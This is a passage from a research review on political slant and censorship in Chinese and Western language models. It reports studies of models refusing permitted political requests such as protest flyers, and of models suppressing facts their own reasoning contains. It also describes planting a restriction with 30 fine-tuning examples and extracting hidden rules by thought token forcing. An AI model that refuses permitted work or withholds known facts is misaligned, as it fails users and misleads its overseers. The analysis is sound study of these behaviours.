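Waight and colleagues write that no single study is decisive, because each study's results have other, possibly more harmless explanations. The secret training data of a commercial model may differ from CulturaX, and a memorised phrase need not affect the opinions a model expresses. Llama 2 was trained on the state text last and in concentrated form. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways besides press freedom.

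The case therefore rests on the six studies together, and state control of the media best explains all their results. Because the studies use different methods, they are stronger evidence together than six audits of one model would be. For example, a mistake in matching web pages could not produce a language gap in GPT-4o.

These results make a slanted answer weaker evidence of what the developer intended. If all nine models are more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, finding the same gap in another Chinese model is almost no evidence of why its developer built it that way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A stray Party slogan in a Chinese answer is somewhat stronger evidence, but still weak, because one is quite likely to appear even if the developer never thought about politics.

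The slant still has a political origin, because officials wrote or selected the articles to persuade Chinese readers. But shaping a domestic newspaper is different from planting text on the web to influence AI models.

### American models hold back too

Models from outside China also refuse some political requests about China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives the full results of the test in which Llama would not write flyers against Xi Jinping. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in ten places. It sent the requests in English from Australia and turned off the optional content filters of the cloud services hosting the models.

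The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. They refused 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The averages hide large differences between models, of which the Board describes eight in detail:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
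|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, DeepSeek's models look about as restrictive as Google's and Meta's, and less restrictive than one of Anthropic's. But only a fifth of the requests about restrictive countries concerned China. If DeepSeek-R1 had refused all of them, those refusals would account for 20 of its 30 percentage points. The pooled figure therefore cannot show whether DeepSeek treats China as a special case.

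The refusals by American models are informative because there is little reason to suspect that anyone ordered them. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer against the king of Cambodia, who has no obvious leverage over Google. Its responses often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch, but the Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. The Board could not determine the cause of the refusals and lists training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

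The results are more consistent with caution than with sympathy for the regimes. The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments than the restrictive ones. They were more likely to advise against joining protests in restrictive countries than in freer ones, but mostly because of the danger to the user.

The results for Taiwan point the same way. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwanese authorities and only 7.5% of those about the other freer places. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. Beijing would hardly object to a flyer against Taiwan's president, so a pro-Beijing slant does not explain this. The models may have become wary of Taiwan as a subject, whichever side the criticism helps. (The Board's figures for other companies' models on Taiwan are less reliable.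 Its table has Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of these requests, while its text says that this model refused none, and the averages suggest that some rows have the wrong labels.)

### One language, two scripts

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English mixes the effects of censorship with those of every other difference between the two languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) keeps the language the same by comparing simplified with traditional Chinese. People in mainland China write in simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model processes the two versions as different symbols and may associate them with different sources.

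They asked seven American models questions of the form "Tell me about...", ten times each in both scripts. The subjects included 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor and 500 political prisoners, with 491 random nouns as a control. They also searched Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to build many training sets, for 326 sites that follow Chinese information controls, and found text from 325 of them.

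When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their language, festivals and crafts, then mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it accused the Chinese government of genocide and described large camps. This is a single example, and answers vary between attempts.

To measure the difference more widely, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell entries in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from those in Chinese Wikipedia. It also distinguished Chinese state media articles from those in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91% accuracy. For four of the seven models, the classifier labelled significantly more answers as censored when they were in simplified rather than traditional characters. A partly different set of four models was also less opinionated in simplified characters.

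Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but that finding depends on generous criteria. A significant result on one of several measures was enough, and any difference in refusals between simplified and traditional characters counted. Overall, the models refused more often in traditional characters, which is hard to attribute to mainland censorship. The random nouns help to rule out general differences between the scripts, but not political ones. Taiwanese and mainland writers might well describe Xi Jinping differently even if nobody censored either group.

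### A claim of intent from ten questions

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) infers deliberate propaganda from differences between models' answers in two languages. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as who governs it and whether it is a country. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government without being evasive or using Beijing's set phrases. Passing therefore required taking a position on a disputed question, but this matters little when comparing one model's answers in two languages.

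| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned Beijing's phrases from Chinese text. DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi did worse in English, which Ko writes suggests "intentional optimization" to spread Beijing's views to English speakers, but elsewhere Ko calls the idea speculative.

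The data can't support that conclusion. Of the six Chinese models, three did worse in English, one did better and two failed every question in both languages. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi, the difference is a single question. Only DeepSeek Chat's gap has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but that value, 0.046, comes from a formula meant for larger samples. An exact calculation for four questions that all changed in the same direction gives 0.125.

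The choice of script could be a more innocent explanation. Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which people in Taiwan use. If a model associates that script with Taiwanese sources, its Chinese answers would improve and its English ones would look worse by comparison. Ko did not test simplified characters but expects they might bring more answers in line with Beijing's position. Repeating the test with a few hundred questions in both scripts would show whether there is a reversal to explain.

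### Do models favour their home countries?

If developers tend to build models to favor their own governments, a French model should rate the French president highly. Chang, Weener and colleagues tested this in *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025). In March 2025, they asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 to 5.

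Mistral rated Emmanuel Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy highly while xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was publicly attacking him. DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi Jinping, and rated Taiwan and Japan highest of the places listed. A government using the model for propaganda would not have chosen these scores. But DeepSeek did rate Xi, Vladimir Putin, China and Russia higher than the Western models did.

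The two results are compatible. English text about world leaders probably moves all four models towards Western opinion, while something else makes DeepSeek rate Xi higher than its rivals do. In simplified Chinese, DeepSeek rated Xi and China even higher. GPT-4o's ratings changed with the language in much the same way, except that it rated Xi far lower.

Chang and colleagues also looked for rules behind the ratings. They told DeepSeek to hold a given opinion of a leader and asked how far it agreed with false statements about that person. For most leaders, DeepSeek agreed more with a false attack when told to hold a lower opinion. For Xi, the assigned opinion made almost no difference, as if a rule protected him. But it made no difference for Macron either, and the test included only one hostile claim about each leader.

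DeepSeek's written reasoning is more suggestive of an explicit rule. When rating Xi, the model called the topic highly sensitive and wrote that it should avoid "commentary on domestic policies". Chang and colleagues treat this as revealing such a rule. They may be right, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its answers, and the model could also have learned this caution from examples.

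Some home-country slant would probably exist without state involvement. Companies train models for their customers' languages, and people write most about their own country. Ko points out that mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, so mainland views would dominate Chinese text even if nobody censored it. Taiwan's strict copyright law, which carries criminal penalties, may also keep Taiwanese writing out of training sets. Ko has not tested how much either factor matters.

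In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues looked at how models answer questions about childhood vaccination schedules, which differ from country to country. The results suggest that health authorities can influence models through the text they publish, especially in a language that few people use outside their country. An institution can have this kind of influence just by publishing a lot of consistent text, and the influence can be benign.

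Nobody knows how much of the slant in China's case would arise without the state. The Llama experiment comes closest to measuring this, because random web pages also made the model's answers more favourable. But censors had already shaped much of that text, and the search for state articles finds only some of what officials write or influence.

### Where the data explanation fails

If training text is the main cause of a slant, the slant should vary greatly with the language of the question, because a model draws most heavily on text in the language it is using. Foreign models trained on similar text should show a similar slant. The model should also lack knowledge of people whom censors removed from the record, and give vague or wrong answers about them. American models match the first two predictions fairly well, and some early Chinese models matched the third. One of them identified Liu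 Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

Training data alone explains the slant in DeepSeek's newer models much less well. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. That figure measures how consistent the difference is, not how large, but training both models on similar web text would not produce it.

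Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss slant that is present in both. Judges rated V4 Pro's Chinese answer as more favourable to China than its English one only 59% of the time. That looks almost balanced, but only because its English answers are also strongly pro-China, even describing the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language, and it ranks V4 Pro as the most pro-China of nine models in both Chinese and English. The odds are about 40 to 1 that V4 Pro's answer would be judged more favourable than the average model's, or about 40 of every 41 comparisons.

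Refusals are harder to explain without an order or intent. Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected refusals more than the language of the question did, and Kimi declined to give Chinese citizens the kind of petition plan it had just written for Canadians.

Training data could still explain the slant if DeepSeek trains on different text from OpenAI. It may use more Chinese sources, and under the national standard it is supposed to filter out much of what contradicts the official account. In the Llama experiment, Chinese state articles also changed the answers in English, so enough of this text might slant a model in both languages. The slant would then come from DeepSeek's own selection of text, partly under Chinese rules, rather than from an accident of the open web. Answers alone cannot show whether that selection or later post-training contributed more to the slant.

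## Where in the system does the restriction sit, and what does that reveal?

Researchers can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters, compare it with another model built on the same base, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and measure activity inside the network. These tests trace much of the restriction in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models to post-training, but they provide little evidence of why anyone put it there.

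### Filters and weights

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model, describes the company's own filter. Software compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards, and uses V3's review to decide whether to withdraw the conversation. Most of the standards concern matters such as violence, self-harm, privacy and bad financial advice. The second requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which could cover everything in China's content rules.

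Users of the official app can sometimes see the filter interrupt or overwrite answers about Tiananmen or Taiwan's political status, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). DeepSeek recommends that companies running the downloaded weights build a similar filter, and says they can customise the standards. A developer determined to control what foreigners read would be unlikely to suggest this, but DeepSeek gives up little by doing so if the weights already contain the restriction.

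Researchers separate the two layers by running the downloaded model on their own machines, with no filter or hidden instructions. Any restriction that remains must be in the weights. If the official service blocks a question that a local copy of the same version answers, the cause is probably a filter or a hidden instruction.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B shows how much the layers can differ. The local copy refused almost nothing in *R1dacted*, but the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Qwen3 Max returned server errors on some of Ko's questions about Taiwan, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model. Its score of zero may therefore reflect the filter as well as the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the layers either, although the gap between requests about China and those about other places also appeared in open-weight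 models.

### DeepSeek-R1 without the filter

*R1dacted* describes R1 as the first known model to keep this kind of political restriction when users ran it themselves. Its researchers took sensitive subjects from an archive of deleted Chinese articles run by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They gathered questions about those subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. From these, they discarded any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe and kept only those R1 restricted.

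The set of 10,030 prompts includes only prompts that R1 restricts, so it can't show how often R1 restricts prompts. A fairer test used 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 restricted every question on 66 of the subjects, and more than 90% of the questions on another 20.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the restricted prompts it skipped this step and gave a set response, which in 97% of cases was official rhetoric rather than a refusal. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times".

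The restriction most likely comes from post-training. R1 summarised and translated articles on sensitive subjects without any sign of restriction, even though the articles would probably have triggered a keyword filter. The restriction seems to depend on a direct question, as one would expect if the model had learned it from sample questions and answers.

A comparison with DeepSeek-V3 supports this. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pre-trained base, so any text missing from pre-training would be missing from both. Yet V3 restricted only 13% of the 10,030 prompts. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 restricted and reached V3 through Microsoft's cloud. But R1 also restricted nearly all the new questions, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Most of it probably comes from what DeepSeek did after pre-training.

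Very little training can produce such a restriction. The researchers added 30 restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then restricted 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also became more restrictive on other sensitive Chinese subjects that were not in the examples. A model trained to repeat the official line on Taiwan may therefore start repeating it on other subjects, so some restriction beyond what the rules require could arise without anyone choosing it.

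### What a model writes before it answers

QwQ rarely refused, but it did refuse a request to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the protests of April 1989, martial law, the crackdown on 3 and 4 June, and many deaths. It then wrote that it could not discuss politically sensitive topics and should avoid specific numbers. The final answer called the subject "highly sensitive and politically complex" and described none of these events.

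The facts were in the weights, so the training text must have contained them. The model learned to leave them out of its answers some other way, most likely in post-training. If the training text had lacked the facts, the reasoning would have been vague or wrong too.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern on a larger scale. They asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's programming interface, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times's archive. The service blocked 12 of them with an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11% of the total, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Neither pattern appeared for any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the blockage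 of the Suez Canal.

The 11% is probably an undercount of slanted answers. An answer that names Taiwan and then recites Beijing's position still contains the keyword, so it would pass this test.

Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, so a filter may have played some part. But the filter DeepSeek describes withdraws conversations rather than writing new answers on a different subject, so the 72 evasive answers more likely came from the weights.

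A second test in the same audit is less convincing. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 would have written without suppression. R1's own answers more often left out words such as "transparency" and "fact", and more often used "innovation", a word the *People's Daily* favours. But two models may choose different words for many reasons, and R1 also left out "dimension" and "core", which censors are unlikely to target.

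A model may contain facts that don't appear in its reasoning, since R1 wrote no reasoning at all on many of the most restricted subjects. Repeated questioning can reveal them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about Falun Gong or Tiananmen but occasionally gave correct ones, so the models did contain the facts.

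This kind of evidence explains omissions better than it explains tone, because a model can pick up a tone from its training text even if it has also learned the facts.

### Signals inside the network

A blog post from May 2026 reported three separate signals inside Alibaba's Qwen 3.5: one for detecting a China-sensitive subject, one for refusing, and one for choosing a style of answer. One author's blog post is weak evidence on its own. The closest support is *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), which tested nine small open-weight models, including two versions of Qwen 3.5, but it also has only one author.

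As a model processes a question, each layer produces thousands of numbers. Frank trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell 24 China-sensitive questions from 24 matched questions on other subjects. The classifier separated the two sets perfectly for every model. But the same method separated food from technology just as well, and it even worked when Frank assigned the labels at random. With only 48 questions and about 4,000 numbers for each, some rule will always fit. Perfect separation is therefore little evidence of a "censorship detector" inside a model without a harder test.

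In a harder test, Frank trained the classifier on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tried it on a sixth. Accuracy was between 94% and 100%, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in China as a general category. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, so a model can recognise these subjects even if its developer isn't Chinese.

The models vary much more in what they do with the subject. Human reviewers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, but they classed 88% of the answers from GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as accurate. Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions with accurate detail in English but refused some questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. The model could produce the facts, but whether it did depended partly on the language of the question.

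Frank then suppressed the signal for political subjects in four models, and their refusals stopped. This is better evidence than the classifier because it shows the signal affects behaviour. Frank concludes that three of the models then answered accurately, but the human ratings show a smaller change. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began confusing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, apparently because the signal also carried facts about the event.

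The Qwen results also offer some evidence that refusal and style are separate. Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. The two Qwen 3.5 models refused none outright, but an AI judge gave both the highest possible score for pro-Beijing framing. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated the newer models as freer. Sixteen questions is a small sample, though, and the AI judges in this study found evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did.

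Qwen3 has also produced what look like style instructions. CEIAS reports that the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the rules Qwen3 gave for questions about China included "Keep the answer positive and constructive". For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rules it gave called for neutral and objective answers. A model may describe its own rules incorrectly, but the contrast is consistent with Qwen3 having learned a style specifically for China.

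The internal machinery involved in political censorship is also involved in ordinary refusals. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied political questions and ordinary harmful requests in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each model, a small component in the middle layers helped set off a refusal, and later components strengthened it. This account is incomplete, since Gemma still refused 29 of 30 requests after Frank interfered with a group of these components. But if a refusal to discuss Tiananmen and a refusal to help with a crime use similar machinery, an evaluator can't infer the developer's purpose from that machinery.

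### What survives in models built on Chinese ones

Later training can weaken a restriction in the weights but does not always remove it. In early 2025, the China Media Project tested several American products based on DeepSeek-R1. The table also includes results for smaller models that DeepSeek made itself.

| Model | What its maker did | What remained | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 hosted by Nvidia | No sign of retraining | State-aligned framing on Taiwan and Xinjiang | China Media Project |
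| Bespoke-Stratos-32B (Bespoke Labs) | Trained it using R1 | Advised an open mind on Taiwan, then declared it part of China, in English and Chinese | China Media Project |
| R1-1776 (Perplexity) | Retrained R1 on about 300 censored topics | More balanced in English, largely unchanged in Chinese | China Media Project |
| Six smaller R1 models (DeepSeek) | Trained Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples | Restriction on at most 0.3% of the English prompts | *R1dacted* |

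The China Media Project published examples without counts, so its test shows that the slant can survive but not how often it does. *R1dacted* supports the English result for R1-1776, which restricted none of the 10,030 prompts. But removing a restriction does not supply missing facts. R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

Restrictions can also come back by accident when a model is compressed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive to the Communist Party. A compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, refused all ten. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one. It had fixed the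 problem by 8 April 2025.

Compression may also have affected the China Media Project's test, which used Perplexity's free service. But compression would not easily explain why only the Chinese answers stayed slanted, since the compressed version that Rager and colleagues tested was restrictive in both languages.

The very low figures for DeepSeek's smaller models may not hold in Chinese. In Frank's study, human reviewers classed 78% of the 7-billion-parameter version's Chinese answers as propaganda. Because DeepSeek built that version on Alibaba's Qwen, the slant could have come from either company. A 70-billion-parameter version is built on Meta's Llama, so a Chinese base model can't explain its refusals. Rager and colleagues found that it refused many sensitive topics, while *R1dacted* found almost no restriction. The two teams used different questions and different definitions of refusal,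 which may account for the disagreement.

These results make the split among the Japanese derivatives of Qwen less surprising. Whether a slant survives in a derived model depends on the base model, the added examples, the language of the question and even how a company stores the weights. A slant is therefore evidence about the model's origins, but only weak evidence about its maker's aims. Bespoke Labs, for example, is a Californian company with no obvious reason to tell its customers that Taiwan belongs to China.

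### Why location does not reveal purpose

A developer obeying Chinese law would put political restrictions into the weights, because the national standard tests the model's raw output. Someone who wanted to influence foreigners through downloaded models would also have to use the weights. Finding a restriction there therefore barely helps an analyst tell legal compliance from covert influence (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

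These tests are better at ruling out the other explanations. They can exclude changes by a hosting company and, when the model's reasoning contains facts that its answer omits, a gap in the training text. Over-compliance is harder to exclude. Rager and colleagues point out that a refusal may come from deliberate training or from the model generalizing what it learned in ways its developers didn't intend, and that telling the two apart requires access to the training data.

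Even the training data might not show the purpose of a restriction. An engineer preparing for a licence review and an official hoping to persuade foreigners could write the same 30 answers about Taiwan. Their instructions and intended readers would differ, but neither is stored in the weights.

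## Is the slant aimed at foreign readers?

A model's answers in different languages offer some evidence of which readers its developer had in mind. Anyone tuning a model to persuade foreigners would want it to work in the languages they read, so it should be at least as slanted in English, Spanish or Arabic as in Chinese. It should also be slanted on subjects that China's domestic rules don't cover, since a campaign abroad would have goals beyond those of the rules.

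Legal compliance and state-coordinated training text should both produce more slant in Chinese than in other languages, so finding that pattern counts against an operation aimed at readers of those other languages. More slant in English than in Chinese would be hard to explain unless someone was targeting people who read English.

American models also favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English, so researchers should compare the language gap in a Chinese model with that in an American one. Language is only a rough guide to where readers live, and an influence operation could aim at people in Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia who read Chinese.

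### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

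The test had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

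In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and talking points, so the scores are not comparable with those from September. Kimi matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the worst Chinese model CAISI had tested on this measure.

The score is the average share of the Party's talking points on a question that a model's answer agrees with. If a question about Taiwan had five talking points and the answer agreed with one, that answer would score 20%. A score of 26% therefore doesn't mean that 26% of the answers were propaganda. A model that agreed with every talking point on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest would score about the same as one that agreed with a quarter of them in every answer. Axios' *AI standards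 institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported the September result as four times as many misleading responses, but the score counts talking points, not responses, and a single response can agree with several.

CAISI calls the result a measure of censorship, which is a little confusing. A bare refusal is the most obvious form of censorship, but it would presumably score zero because it repeats no talking points.

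CAISI built some of its tests with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but the announcement doesn't identify who chose the talking points. The choice matters because it requires judging which statements are misleading and which belong to the Party. The US government also had an interest in the result. The evaluation responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Still, a biased list would affect a model's scores in every language, so it can't easily explain why Kimi scored 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

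The score measures the content of a model's answers, so it doesn't show why a model repeats the talking points. American models also repeat a few of them, though no one suspects OpenAI, for example, of working for the Party.

Kimi's language pattern is moderately strong evidence against an operation aimed at readers of other languages. Such an operation would be very unlikely to leave out Spanish and Arabic, which have hundreds of millions of speakers, many of them in developing countries whose support Beijing wants.

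CAISI did not report a similar test for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its May 2026 evaluation of that model covers hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost. The omission is unfortunate because V4 Pro comes closer than Kimi to the pattern an influence operation would produce. In the follow-up audit to the *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues, V4 Pro's English answers were nearly as favourable to Beijing as its Chinese ones. Thorough post-training in both languages could also explain this. An equally strong slant in Arabic would be harder to explain that way, since a developer preparing for a Chinese licence has little reason to work on the model's Arabic answers.

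### Questions that never mention China

CAISI asked about China directly. A model built for persuasion might influence readers more by putting favourable remarks about China into answers on other subjects, where readers would not expect them. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such remarks. Most of the researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei, and one is at Taiwan's National Defense University.

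Researchers took 1,200 Chinese-language news stories from March 2024 to February 2025 and had an OpenAI model turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, which gave 7,200 answers.

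GPT-4o then scored each answer on five features, including slogans, emotional appeals and the treatment of dissent. It marked an answer as propaganda if any feature was even slightly present. The table shows how many answers it marked as propaganda.

| Subject | Questions | R1, simplified | R1, traditional | R1, English | o3-mini-high, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,200 | 82 | 29 | 1 | 58 |
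| International relations | 90 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Culture and entertainment | 162 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Daily life | 126 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tourism | 48 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the bias spreads into cultural and lifestyle content, in line with China's long-standing use of soft power. The culture results give this some support. But the daily-life finding is based on three answers, and the American model did exactly as badly as the Chinese one on tourism. The marking was also generous, since a human annotator confirmed only 80% of a small sample of R1's marked answers.

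These remarks almost never appeared in English. R1 produced one marked answer in English out of 1,200, and o3-mini-high produced two. Taiwanese readers, who use traditional characters and are an obvious target for Beijing, got about a third as many marked answers as readers of simplified Chinese. R1 sometimes used simplified characters to answer questions written in traditional ones, so the true difference between the scripts may be larger.

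The results for hostility towards the United States are more suspicious. Hostility appeared in 60 of R1's answers in simplified Chinese, 29 in traditional Chinese and five in English, but in none of o3-mini-high's answers. China's content rules don't obviously require a chatbot to criticise American budget disputes, so this may be slant on a subject the rules don't cover. But here too the slant nearly disappears in English. The difference between the models could come from Chinese news coverage of the United States, if DeepSeek trains on more of it than OpenAI does.

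R1's near-perfect English record seems to conflict with *R1dacted*, where the same model recited official rhetoric in English on dozens of subjects. The questions probably explain the difference. *R1dacted* named sensitive subjects such as Taiwan's independence movement, while Huang and colleagues removed every name from their questions. R1 apparently slants its English answers only when a question raises a sensitive subject. A developer who had to comply with a list of forbidden content would get this result, whereas one who wanted to improve China's reputation abroad would have reason to slant answers to ordinary questions too.

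### When the English answer is worse

The China Media Project (CMP) has published the best-known evidence in the other direction. In one experiment, CMP asked Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts spoken questions, "Is negative international public opinion about China a national security risk?" three times each in English, Chinese and Danish.

Qwen gave long answers in Chinese and Danish. According to these, negative foreign opinion was not a security risk in itself, but China had to manage it through "public opinion channeling", the state's practice of steering public debate with official information. All three of its English answers avoided the question. They described China's role in the world as beneficial and blamed negative opinion on misinformation, misunderstanding or "deliberate smearing". CMP suggests that the Chinese regulator and Alibaba may see English speakers as a priority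 target.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between languages on this question. If language made no difference, the three evasive answers out of nine would all be the English ones only once in 84 times. But all nine answers concern the same question, so they provide almost no evidence about others. CMP itself calls the research preliminary.

The difference is also smaller than it sounds. The Chinese and Danish answers explained a Party policy more frankly, but they also accepted it, so they still reflected the official view. The Danish result also fits poorly with CMP's explanation, since Danes are foreigners too, although an operation with limited resources might start with English.

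CMP based its question on sample test questions that the regulator appears to endorse. *Guided Intelligence*, a longer report by Colville, who wrote up the experiment, with Yang and two colleagues, describes these samples. One asks whether foreign media often report inaccurately on China, and another asks how to spread "anti-China propaganda" that would influence people overseas. Domestic testing therefore covers foreign opinion of China, and a developer preparing for a licence could have trained Qwen to handle the subject. This doesn't explain why only the English answers were evasive. A developer might have had more English training examples on the subject, but that is a guess.

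In its other experiment, the China Media Project (CMP) got Qwen3 to produce the "positive and constructive" rule for answers about China. CMP used thought token forcing, in which researchers write the first words of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Here they wrote that the model had to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", then started a numbered list.

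The question is leading because it tells the model that it has learned special rules about China and invites it to list them. Language models tend to give a plausible answer whether or not such rules exist. The same opening produced neutral rules for the United States, Kenya and Belgium, which partly answers this objection. When the question was about China's reputation for human rights, the model's list included avoiding "any direct references to Western countries or their standards".

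CMP concludes that Alibaba trained Qwen3 to deliver positive messages about China to an international audience. The experiment supports the claim about positive messages but not the claim about the audience, because CMP reports no Chinese version for comparison. One of the rules was to answer in English, but that could be because the question was in English. China's domestic rules forbid harming the nation's image, so a developer trying to comply with them would also have reason to teach a model to stay positive.

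### Qwen, Kimi and a chatbot for Muslims

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for *Guided Intelligence*. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese "information guidance". All ten companies used Chinese models, so the study had no comparison group. Given the results for ChatGPT and Claude, an American company's model might not have been completely free of it either.

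The report is a qualitative study that mostly gives examples instead of counts. The researchers asked each question once, or three times if they had reasonable doubt about the first answer. The examples show how a model's answers vary, but not how often each kind of answer occurs.

The answers from Alibaba's models varied between foreign languages with no clear plan behind the differences. When asked about China's international reputation, Qwen2.5 listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. Qwen3's English answers aggressively defended China's conduct in Xinjiang, but its Thai and Hindi answers cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. India is a rival of China with a border dispute and more than a billion people, so an influence campaign would be unlikely to neglect Hindi. Uneven training across languages seems a more likely explanation.

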